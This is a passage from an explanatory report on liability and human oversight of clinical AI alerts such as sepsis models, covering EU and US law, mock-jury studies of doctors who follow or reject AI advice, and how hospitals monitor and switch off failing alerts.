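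Liability under the directive is strict, so the patient doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. She must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive eases that burden, as Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*. A court can order a company to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible, and can presume a defect if the company withholds that evidence or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

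These rules are hard to apply to a risk score. At the threshold in the Michigan example, Epic's newer sepsis model misses 16 of every 41 septic patients even when it works as designed, so one missed patient doesn't prove a defect. A patient would have a stronger case if a programming error had caused the software to leave out a laboratory result, or if the model was far less accurate than its manufacturer had said.

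The directive also leaves claims based on fault, such as negligence by a doctor or hospital, to each country's own law. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help patients with these claims, but in 2025 it listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### How people judge a doctor who rejects AI advice

Because there are so few court judgments to study, researchers have asked people to judge invented cases. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) uses the case of Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI system recommends either the standard or a nonstandard dose of a chemotherapy drug, and her doctor either accepts or rejects the advice. The treatment harms her in every version of the case.

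The final analysis covered 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Each read one randomly chosen version and rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The lay participants imagined being jurors. The physicians imagined being medical experts in the case, because German judges rely heavily on court-appointed experts.

Tacconelli and colleagues compared the ratings with four models of how people assign liability.

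- **Follow AI:** accepting the advice protects the doctor, whatever the dose.
- **Follow standard care:** giving the standard dose protects her, whatever the AI recommended.
- **Follow both:** each of these helps, so accepting standard advice is safest and rejecting it is riskiest.
- **Discretionary:** people defer to the doctor, so all four versions get similar ratings.

The table shows the average ratings, along with those from an earlier US experiment with the same scenario by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

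| AI's advice and doctor's response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

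(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint.)

All three recent groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. When the advice was nonstandard, they rated accepting and rejecting it about the same. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the follow-both model fits every group best. The evidence is weaker for the German physicians. Whether the dose was standard made no significant difference to their ratings, as the follow-AI model predicts, but a group of 248 could easily be too small to detect a modest effect.

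These results may encourage doctors to defer to the AI. US adults in 2023 rated the standard dose 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if the doctor gave it against the AI's advice. For the nonstandard dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. Agreeing with the AI raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29. Rejecting the advice did not earn a significantly better rating than accepting it in any group, so a doctor who cared only about liability would have little reason to reject it.

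A sepsis alert usually calls for a standard protocol, so a doctor who declines it could be in the position that participants rated lowest. But choosing a chemotherapy dose is a poor comparison for responding to an alert, because Ella's doctor knows the diagnosis and has to choose a dose, whereas Weir doesn't know whether her patient is ill and could examine him before treating.

The study also covers only two of the four outcomes in Weir's case. Tobia and colleagues point out that the doctors in it either accepted wrong advice or rejected correct advice.

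Rejecting standard advice lowered ratings much less in the later US data, by 0.71 points compared with 1.90 in 2020. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the two studies may have recruited different kinds of participants. Attitudes may have changed again since 2023. Even the lowest-rated decision in the later US data averaged 4.74, above the middle of the scale, so the average participant leaned toward calling it reasonable.

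"About the same" is also a loose description of the physicians' ratings. Tacconelli and colleagues decided in advance to treat two ratings as equivalent if they differed by less than half a standard deviation, or roughly 0.7 to 0.8 points. The physicians' results are compatible with an advantage of up to 0.67 points for accepting nonstandard advice, which is nearly as large as the 0.72-point advantage they gave to accepting standard advice.

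### Mock juries

In a 2025 study led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In a case involving a missed brain bleed, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). When the AI had caught the bleed, 72.9% sided with the patient (Bettelheim, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, 2026).

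Participants were more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. Among those told that both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share who sided with the patient fell from half to a third when they also learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Error rates could also matter a great deal for sepsis alerts. A doctor at Michigan could tell a jury that 163 of every 188 patients the model flags do not have sepsis, if the hospital had measured this and the judge allowed the evidence.

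In 2026, Bernstein's team tested whether the radiologist's own conduct affected how people judged liability. All 282 participants read that the AI had flagged a brain bleed and that the radiologist had then looked at the scan and seen none. In one version, the radiologist had also read the scan before getting the AI's result. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

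The participants may have valued a judgment that the AI hadn't influenced, or they may have given credit for extra work. The difference matters for ward doctors, who often haven't made their own assessment before the alert.

Real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case together, which could weaken or strengthen these effects. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, but lawyers negotiate settlements partly by predicting what a jury would do.

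### Do clinicians take the blame for other people's choices?

Johns Hopkins researchers argued in 2025 that because people see clinicians as controlling the technology, "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator." They noted that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. But a doctor usually can't choose the model, change its threshold or check all its inputs, and her hospital may require her to use it. On this argument, blaming her is unfair and does little to prevent the next injury, because it gives the people who could fix the system less reason to do so.

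In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors if they require a particular product. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's proposals also target vendors' indemnification clauses, the contract terms that determine who pays for a claim.

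But a doctor who faces no consequences for an error has less reason to check an alert, and she may be the last person who can stop a mistake. The AMA wants AI to support physicians' judgment rather than replace it, and physicians who claim the final decision can't easily disclaim responsibility for its consequences. Michelle Mello, the law professor who wrote the review with Guha, also thinks the legal risk to doctors is manageable. She says in Stanford FSI's *Legal Risks and Rewards of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that responsible use of AI can protect physicians "fairly well" because negligence depends on what a reasonable person would do.

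There is little direct evidence that shifting liability would make clinicians less careful. Fear of lawsuits seems to affect their decisions, but not always for the better. Madeira and colleagues cite a survey of 254 Italian psychiatrists, most of whom reported practicing defensively. When a sepsis alert fires, the choice easiest to defend in court may be the less careful one of ordering antibiotics without examining the patient.

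A badly written legal shield could make that worse. If "as intended" came to mean following the recommendation, the law would protect a doctor who accepted a wrong alert but not one who rejected a correct alert. The law would need to protect reasoned refusals on the same terms to avoid this.

Madeira and colleagues propose dividing responsibility according to who could have controlled and prevented the harm, though they are writing about psychiatry and don't present this as settled law. By that standard, Weir would be responsible for not phoning the nurse, if she had time to. The hospital would be responsible for not explaining the score and for requiring a senior physician's approval to decline an alert. Making the hospital pay for harm caused by the approval rule would give it a reason to change the rule, which Weir has no power to do.

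## What does the law require of human oversight?

Under negligence law, courts judge a decision after a patient has been harmed, but regulators can set conditions before a hospital switches on an alert. The European Union did this in its AI Act of 2024, although as of December 2026 the Act's oversight duties do not yet apply to medical software. In the United States, federal law classifies decision-support software as a medical device based partly on whether clinicians can check its recommendations for themselves.

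### What makers must build in

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the oversight rule for their makers, as amended to July 2026. A maker must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The maker can build safeguards into the software, specify measures for the buyer to carry out, or do both. "As appropriate and proportionate", the people who oversee the system must be able to:

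- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation, or decide not to use it
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

For a sepsis alert, the power to disregard the output matters most. A stop button could silence the alert for every patient, which doesn't help a doctor who doubts it for only one. The duty on interpretation also matters, because a maker that displays only a number from 0 to 100 makes misreading more likely. Hannah Weir, the night doctor in the invented case, read a score of 71 as a 71% chance of sepsis.

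Article 14's wording on automation bias is weaker. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of the bias, but the article doesn't expressly require anyone to measure how often they follow wrong advice. Awareness may not be enough, since errors planted in ChatGPT's advice misled even physicians trained in using AI.

Article 14 also describes automation bias only as relying too much on a system's output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) interprets this as overtrust. A nurse who misses sepsis because no alert appeared has arguably also relied on the output, but Article 14 doesn't mention such cases.

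### Whom a hospital must put in charge

Article 26 covers the organizations that use high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a hospital must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also follow the maker's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed may endanger people, it must suspend use and tell the maker and the authorities. The hospital must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and inform affected staff and their representatives before introducing the system at work.

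Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) report in *The EU AI Act* that fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. They also cite a study for the EU in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for the Act.

Article 26 comes closer than Article 14 to describing real authority, but it leaves two large gaps. It doesn't mention time, and it doesn't guarantee enough staff to examine a flagged patient. "Support" could include those staff, but the same article leaves hospitals free to organize their own resources.

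The law also doesn't require the overseer to be the person who receives the alert. Weir's hospital could name the senior physician, who is asleep at home but has training and full authority. A regulator could object that Article 14 calls for effective oversight while the system is in use, which a sleeping overseer can't provide. The text supports that objection, but someone would have to enforce it.

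The logging duty has a similar limit. It covers records the system generates automatically, so a hospital could keep every log and still not know why its doctors accepted or refused alerts.

### Which medical software is high-risk, and when the duties begin

According to official guidance summarized in GMP Publishing's *EU*, medical AI is high-risk under the Act's product rules if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device requires assessment by a notified body. A notified body is an outside organization that checks products against EU law. Every device in class IIa or above qualifies, according to the guidance's table, which the law firm Hogan Lovells reproduces. Bird & Bird's *Navigating the interplay of MDR and AIA* puts most medical AI in those classes, and a commercial sepsis alert would very probably fall into one of them.

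A hospital that builds a device for its own use is normally outside this category, unless a notified body assesses the device. Two wards could therefore run equally risky sepsis models, one bought and one built in-house, and Articles 14 and 26 would protect only the staff using the bought one.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

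| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Duty to promote staff's understanding of AI, which the 2026 amendments softened |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including emergency patient triage |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in medical devices, a year later than first planned |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

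For now, a European hospital that uses a sepsis alert must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but under the amended text it need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Device law and national law also apply.

Many alerts may also be exempt from the later duties. The exemption covers systems already on the market when those duties begin, including new copies of the same model, unless their design changes significantly. If a company first sells a sepsis model in June 2028, a private hospital could buy that model in 2032 without taking on the duties in Article 26. This gives makers a reason to put off redesigns that could help patients. The second version of Epic's sepsis model, for example, was much better than the first.

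The rules could also change again before 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply in full. The provisions it may limit include Article 14 but not Article 26.

A separate proposal to revise device law goes further and would free medical devices from the high-risk duties unless the Commission specifically reimposed them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU.

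In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the trade association MedTech Europe supports a single set of rules. It argues that device law is already rigorous, and that a second set adds cost and delays useful products without making patients safer. That may well be true of technical testing. But device law mostly covers manufacturers, whereas Article 26 requires hospitals to give overseers training and authority. If lawmakers removed Article 26 along with the duplicate tests, they would remove that duty too.

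### The US test

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To be excluded, software must meet all four conditions below. The right-hand column shows how each condition applies to a sepsis alert that uses routine vital signs and laboratory results.

| Condition, simplified | Does the sepsis alert meet it? |
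|---|---|
| It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and monitors | Probably, because the FDA doesn't generally treat occasional vital signs as a pattern |
| It displays or analyzes medical information | Yes |
| It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations | No, because the FDA treats the alert as a specific diagnosis or directive |
| It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software | No, because the decision is urgent |

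Under FDA policy, software that detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a professional is a device (FDA, 2026). So is an alert for deterioration based on hourly pulse and oxygen readings, which fails all four conditions.

The FDA published its final guidance on clinical decision support software on January 6, 2026, replacing a 2022 version, and reissued it with a minor correction on January 29 (*Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026). According to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), the FDA used to count urgency against software under the third condition but now considers it only under the fourth. A sepsis alert is a device under both approaches.

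The revision is more lenient on longer-term forecasts. If only one recommendation makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. This policy covers a score for a patient's future risk of heart problems, but not one for the risk in the next 24 hours. It also covers an estimate of the risk of death within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, but not a forecast of death in the hospital that uses near real-time measurements and tells staff when to escalate care.

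The FDA singles out urgent software because people rely more on automated advice when they lack time to consider anything else. It also counts failing to act when not prompted as automation bias, while the AI Act leaves this unclear. In effect, the FDA accepts that a hurried clinician's final say is a poor safeguard, but it responds by regulating the product. The test does not require a hospital to give Weir ten more minutes, and a sepsis model can legally be a device even if the FDA has never reviewed it.

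The FDA's guidance isn't binding, and the statute doesn't mention urgency, so a company could argue in court that its alert shows enough for a doctor to check it quickly. The FDA recommends that exempt software describe its inputs, how developers tested it and which patient data are missing. A notice of missing data would help a doctor on a night shift, but adding one wouldn't exempt a sepsis alert, because under the guidance its urgency alone disqualifies it. The FDA could still ask for the notice when it reviews the alert as a device.

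### US rules on discrimination, insurers and retaliation

In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act that placed a duty on hospitals themselves. As issued, the rule bars discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients' care, whether or not the tools use AI. From May 2025, health care organizations that receive federal funds had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. If a sepsis model uses age and often wrongly flags older patients, as at the Tufts hospitals, the hospital should look into it. The rule gives a doctor who notices the problem no particular power to override the model.

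California's Senate Bill 1120, in effect since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make those decisions. The law doesn't apply to a hospital's sepsis alert, and it doesn't stop a forecast like UnitedHealth's nH Predict from influencing which cases reach the physicians.

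A nurse who refuses to follow an alert has less specific protection. Section 1278.5 of California's Health and Safety Code bars hospitals from retaliating against staff who complain about the quality of care, but it may not protect staff who refuse an instruction, as the Nevada nurse Adam Hart did.

### Where sports injury software falls

A company can often keep its sports software outside device law by choosing what it claims the software does. The FDA does not treat activity monitors as devices if their makers don't market them for a medical purpose, and the Cures Act also excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. A product sold to "balance training load" may therefore escape regulation, while one sold to detect an early stress fracture probably would not. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* warns that claims about diseases or clinical decisions can bring even low-risk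 wearables under FDA oversight.

The FDA also revised its policy on wellness products in January 2026. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* says the new version keeps the hands-off approach of 2019. According to the National Law Review, the policy can cover wearables that measure blood pressure or oxygen if they meet certain criteria, and the FDA did not ask for public comment before revising it.

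If an injury score has a medical purpose, the exemption for decision support applies only if the software is for health professionals, which includes physiotherapists but not coaches.

The EU definition of a medical device includes products meant to predict or prevent disease, but for injuries it lists only diagnosis, monitoring, treatment, alleviation and compensation. Software that forecasts a hamstring tear in a healthy player is therefore arguably not a medical device, though software that monitors an existing tear could be.

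The EU AI Act's employment provisions may give players more protection. Annex III covers systems intended to allocate work according to personal traits, evaluate workers' performance, or inform decisions about their contracts. This could include a score sold to help a club pick its team or renew contracts. From December 2027, the club would then have to tell players and their representatives before using the score. Until then, AI law offers little help to a player whose coach drops her because of a false alarm.

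### The rules against the five conditions of authority

| Rule | Information the score lacks | Time | Competence | Permission to refuse | Protection for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14 | Not required | Not mentioned | Overseers must be able to understand the system | Overseers must be able to disregard the output | Not mentioned |
| EU, Article 26 | Not required | Perhaps part of "support" | Required | "Authority" required | Not mentioned |
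| US device test | Exempt software should show what is unknown | Urgent software loses the exemption, but clinicians gain no time | Users should be able to understand the basis | Exempt software must not direct judgment | Not covered |
| California, insurers | Reviewer must consider the patient's own circumstances | Not guaranteed | License and relevant competence required | Clinician decides | Not covered by this rule |

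Legislators have done more about clinicians' competence and permission to override AI alerts than about their time to review alerts or their protection if they refuse to follow one. A hospital can document competence with a certificate and permission with a policy, while giving clinicians time costs money.

### Can a law make anyone pay attention?

Critics of these rules object that a legislature can require a doctor to review the software's output but can't make her think about it. She may click "accept" because she is tired, or because she would have made the same mistake as the software, as the family doctors in Madrid often did. Tambone and colleagues call for research on the second problem, which they term error convergence. When it occurs, a law that requires a doctor's approval doesn't protect the patient.

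The objection is right about attention, but attention depends on conditions that a law can regulate. An inspector can check whether a named person was free to examine flagged patients overnight, whether that person had learned how often the alerts are wrong, and whether declining an alert took more steps than accepting one. A law can also forbid employers from punishing clinicians who give reasons for declining an alert. These measures would not make every doctor careful, but without them even careful doctors may be unable to act on what they notice.

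Regulators may settle for paperwork, because certificates are much easier to inspect than working conditions. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes a different approach, proposed by the scholar Ben Green, in which an institution would have to justify and evaluate its use of a system, subject to democratic review and approval. For a sepsis alert, a hospital might have to show that its staff catch bad alerts before it could count their review as a safeguard. This would put the burden of proof on the organization that sets the staffing levels and the alert threshold. The hospital would still need someone at the bedside to notice problems that a review board can't see, such as a loose pain pump.

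## What must a hospital do after launch to keep clinicians in charge?

Clinicians may find it much harder to refuse a bad alert a year after launch than in the first week. The colleague who understood the model's score may have left, and false alarms may have become more common. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* explains that a model's behavior can change without anyone modifying it, for instance because the hospital treats different patients or changes how it codes diseases. The hospital therefore has to keep checking both the model and whether staff can still question it.

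### The owner, the silent test and the threshold

Agyei (2026) argues in *Beyond the algorithm* that responsibility for validating, monitoring and correcting clinical AI is not always clear. Most US hospitals share it among several parties, according to the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025). If four committees hear that an alert is misfiring, each may assume another is dealing with it. A named clinical owner prevents this, provided she can change the threshold or suspend the alert herself. If she has to wait for a quarterly meeting, staff must work with the faulty alert until then.

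A model with good published results may not work locally. A hospital can find this out without putting patients at risk by first running the model in silent mode, with its scores hidden from staff. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose performance dropped markedly in its first silent trial, before any clinician had used it. FDA clearance does not replace this test. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials and publications on every AI device the agency had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025, and found studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions for only three.

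A silent test can't show how staff will respond to alerts, so the hospital also has to review the alert threshold after launch. Otherwise, staff may get more false alarms than they can handle. At Michigan, where 4.1% of patients had sepsis, about one in eight flagged patients had it. If the share of patients with sepsis fell to 2%, perhaps because the hospital began admitting healthier patients, only about one in 15 flagged patients would have it, even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

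### Disagreements and overrides

When a nurse and a doctor disagree about an alert, someone with authority has to decide the patient's treatment within minutes. Otherwise the more senior person tends to win, regardless of who is right. Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient, got a decision only because a physician overheard the argument. Someone should also report the disagreement to the alert's owner afterward, or the next nurse may have the same argument about the same fault.

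A hospital should use clinicians' reasons for overriding alerts to improve the system, so that clinicians don't have to keep rejecting the same kind of false alarm. Suppose doctors decline 12 alerts in a month because they attribute the patient's fast pulse to pain after surgery. Each doctor sees only one or two of these cases, so nobody notices the pattern unless the alert's owner reads all 12 reasons. She could then have nurses check the pain pump before the alert goes to a doctor. She should also tell the doctors how the 12 patients fared, so that they can learn whether pain was a reliable reason to decline.

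### Monitoring for changed performance

Monitoring is meant to catch a loss of accuracy before it harms many patients, but a hospital that tracks only overall accuracy can miss a drop on one ward. Suppose a model catches 60 of every 100 sepsis cases, and ten of the 100 are on a transplant ward. If a new laboratory method cuts the number the model catches on that ward from six to three, its overall sensitivity falls only from 60% to 57%. To notice such a drop, the hospital needs separate figures for its main wards and patient groups.

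A hospital also needs to track more than one measure of a model's performance. El Arab and colleagues describe a study in which a model's risk estimates became less accurate, although it still ranked patients about as well as before. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC, which measures ranking, would have missed the change.

A successful alert prevents some of the events it predicts. If the model is then retrained on data from those patients, it may rate similar patients as low risk and stop flagging them. One study in the review found that hospitals could avoid harmful retraining by accounting for this effect when they monitor the model. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals validate and approve each update against criteria they set beforehand, and that they be able to restore the old version.

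### When to switch an alert off

A stop rule states in advance what result will end an alert's use and who will switch it off. Without one, a failing alert can stay on for months while staff argue about whether the results are bad enough to turn it off. The person named in the rule also needs the power to act. *Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care* lists authority to pause or modify a system among the things hospitals should explicitly define.

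Suppose an alert flags 60 patients a month on a ward, and about eight of them (13%) usually have sepsis. The hospital could suspend the alert if four or fewer flagged patients have sepsis in each of two consecutive months. Chance alone would produce one such month about one time in ten, but two in a row only about one time in 100. The owner should suspend the alert the same day for more urgent faults, such as laboratory results no longer reaching the model.

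A hospital can safely switch off an alert only if staff have another process to return to. If nurses stopped screening patients for sepsis when the alert was introduced, they need to resume screening before the hospital switches the alert off.

### Two deployments in an English hospital

*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (Adesuyi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a 46-item checklist for hospitals to complete before launching an AI system. The team, based mainly at George Eliot Hospital NHS Trust in Nuneaton, England, drew the items largely from problems with two of the trust's AI projects, one for detecting fractures and one for prostate MRI scans. The trust's staff then scored each project retrospectively, giving one point for each item that was in place when the project began, half a point for each that was partly in place and zero for each that was absent.

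| Checklist area | Fracture detection | Prostate MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Information governance and ethics | 100% | 100% |
| Purpose of the system | 86% | 71% |
| Clinical safety and accountability | 86% | 71% |
| Procurement, liability and financial risk | 80% | 80% |
| Operational and technical integration | 80% | 60% |
| Local validation and performance | 67% | 50% |
| Workforce readiness | 60% | 40% |
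| Monitoring and stop rules | 40% | 20% |

The trust had completed information governance before either project began, but it had few arrangements for detecting or stopping a failing system. It was also unclear at first what should happen when a clinician disagreed with the fracture software. Staff confidence in that software varied between shifts, so a hospital that trains mainly day staff may leave night doctors least prepared to question an alert.

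These percentages are weak evidence about other hospitals. They come from two imaging projects at one trust, the trust's own staff did the scoring, and nobody measured whether independent raters would agree. The monitoring area has only five items, so a single item accounts for the difference between 40% and 20%. The prostate project was still an early pilot. And because the checklist came from problems in these same projects, scoring them against it was bound to show gaps. Adesuyi and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist still needs testing elsewhere, and they don't offer the scores as a standard for deciding whether to launch.

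Their checklist assigns the work to the clinical lead for the patients concerned, who completes it with help from safety, nursing, technology and data staff. Any disagreement they can't resolve goes to the trust's clinical safety or digital governance group.

### Does clinicians' oversight end at launch?

In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026) makes the much broader claim that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live." Yesil bases this on a review of 12 studies but doesn't name the review or its authors. According to Yesil, none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch, although nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing.

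That finding shows what the researchers reported, which may differ from what the hospitals did. A paper about building and testing a model may end before routine use begins, so its authors may have no reason to describe a committee that meets two years later. Guidelines may not prompt them to either. Evans (2026) notes limitations in how existing frameworks and reporting guidelines for this kind of software cover clinicians' involvement.

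Some hospitals do keep monitoring and adjusting their systems after launch. Duke lengthened the pause between its deterioration alerts at nurses' request. El Arab and colleagues also describe one system whose results senior doctors kept checking and another whose operators tracked user feedback and technical failures. The 12 studies may still reflect a common weakness, but confirming that would require asking hospitals who is responsible for each alert and what they have changed in response to clinicians' complaints.

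The review by El Arab and colleagues is a better guide to the evidence, though they found little of it. They screened 628 papers published by February 2026 and included 18, only some of which reported monitoring a system in live use. Most came from wealthy countries, and many concerned medical images. They excluded hospitals' unpublished reports and manufacturers' documents, so their review too may miss oversight that nobody described in a journal.

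Monitoring seemed most useful when someone had to act on the results, for example by correcting a fault or replacing the model. But hardly any trials compare ways of monitoring, so the evidence for the practices above is mostly reasoning and individual examples. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) adds one example, an assistant in the health record whose developers combined clinicians' live feedback with technical monitoring and cost tracking. This suggests that continuous oversight is feasible.

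### How many hospitals test their tools?

In 2025, 70% of US hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). The most recent national figures on testing are from a year earlier. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports what share of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated all or most of them.

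| Evaluation | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Bias | 45% | 56.9% |
| Monitoring after launch | No figure | 58.1% |

The 2024 survey included a question about evaluation with the hospital's own data, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. But the hospitals reported on their own practices, and a "yes" could mean a six-month silent test or a brief look at a few dozen records.

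A smaller survey covered only 25 executives, 23 of whom (92%) said their health systems evaluated AI tools from outside companies before using them. UPMC Enterprises (2026) calls this testing "nearly universal," but the methods differed. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, they ranged from formal test cases with the vendor to limited pilots.

Hospitals that build their own predictive models are more likely to test them locally than hospitals that use models from their records vendor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. This is probably because building and testing a model require similar skills. The hospitals least able to judge a vendor's model are therefore the least likely to test it.

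### The BioButton

UC Davis Health stopped using the BioButton chest sensor, which it had called "transformational," after trying it on a transplant unit. This is a rare public example of a hospital stopping such a system. Melissa Beebe, the unit's nurse and union representative, told Scientific American that she asked hospital leaders for a formal discussion before the rollout, as her union's contract allowed.

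Nurses asked how quickly they had to respond to alerts and whether the sensor would work on different body types. Beebe felt that leaders saw nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology. Nurses did hear that the device could help detect bleeding in the brain, a particular risk for their patients. Beebe objected that pulse, temperature and breathing change late in that kind of stroke. The sensor didn't measure earlier signs, such as slurred speech and difficulty waking.

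Beebe says she often followed up the device's vague alerts and found nothing. UC Davis dropped the device after about a year. By then, she says, the hospital was finding that nurses noticed the sickest patients' decline much faster than the device detected it. That fits the hospital's own explanation that the alerts had no clear advantage over the monitors it already used.

Several features of the trial probably made stopping easier. The hospital could compare the device with its existing monitors, and it still had those monitors after the device was removed. Because the trial was a pilot, the hospital had to decide at the end whether to adopt the device, and it could decline without dismantling a system that staff across the hospital relied on.

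It is less clear whether the nurses' objections made a difference. Their contract entitled them to a discussion but apparently not to a veto, and the hospital went ahead. The pilot might have ended sooner if the nurses and the hospital had agreed on a stop rule at that discussion. But a single unit may have too few deteriorating patients to reveal a modest benefit, so the result doesn't prove the sensor would be useless elsewhere.

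### Nurses' part in choosing tools

Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, worries that developers build clinical tools without nurses' input and that nurses then have no part in governing them. Hagland (2026), in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, reports that he wants two kinds of nurse involved. A nurse who specializes in information systems can explain how an alert moves through the health record, and a triage nurse can explain what happens when it arrives during an assessment. Goettl still values sepsis models' ability to connect small changes over several hours with details from a patient's history.

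Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, told Scientific American that his team had doctors but no nurses until the chief nursing officer objected. He now advises asking nurses first and believing them over doctors when the two disagree. At Mount Sinai in New York, any employee can propose a tool, and a wound-care nurse suggested one that predicts bedsores. Robbie Freeman, the health system's chief digital transformation officer, says many staff use it, partly because the nurse trains her colleagues. Her example shows that nurses can help a tool gain acceptance, but it isn't evidence that the tool is accurate.

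A union contract can require a hospital to involve nurses. Besides requiring a discussion before launch, it could make the hospital state response times in writing and bar the hospital from disciplining a nurse who gives a clinical reason for declining an alert. Laws on AI oversight mostly lack this protection from discipline.

In November 2025, members of the New York State Nurses Association told a city council committee that some large private hospital systems were spending on AI while their units lacked staff. By mid-January 2026, 15,000 nurses in the city were on strike for safer staffing and workplace protections. Scientific American went to press during the strike, so its account doesn't include the outcome or any terms on AI. A staffing guarantee could increase nurses' control over alerts as much as a clause about AI, because it would give them time to check the patient.

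### Cost and delay

Oversight requires staff that many hospitals don't have. *Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care* lists protected time for clinical leaders, technical support, legal review and vendor management among the requirements, and calls these functions expensive and scarce. The American Hospital Association treats oversight of predictive models as a matter for hospital boards, but warns that rural and independent hospitals are falling behind in using the models. Costly oversight requirements could widen that gap.

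Small hospitals also need longer to test a model. To estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within ten percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 92 sepsis cases. If 4.1% of patients have sepsis, a hospital with 3,000 patients a month sees that many cases in less than a month, while one with 200 patients a month needs about 11 months.

Hospitals could share some of this work through regional testing and common monitoring tools, as the mental health paper proposes. A small hospital could then rely on the region's estimate of accuracy, but it would still have to choose its own threshold. It could spend a few weeks checking that its data reach the model correctly and counting how many alerts each threshold produces.

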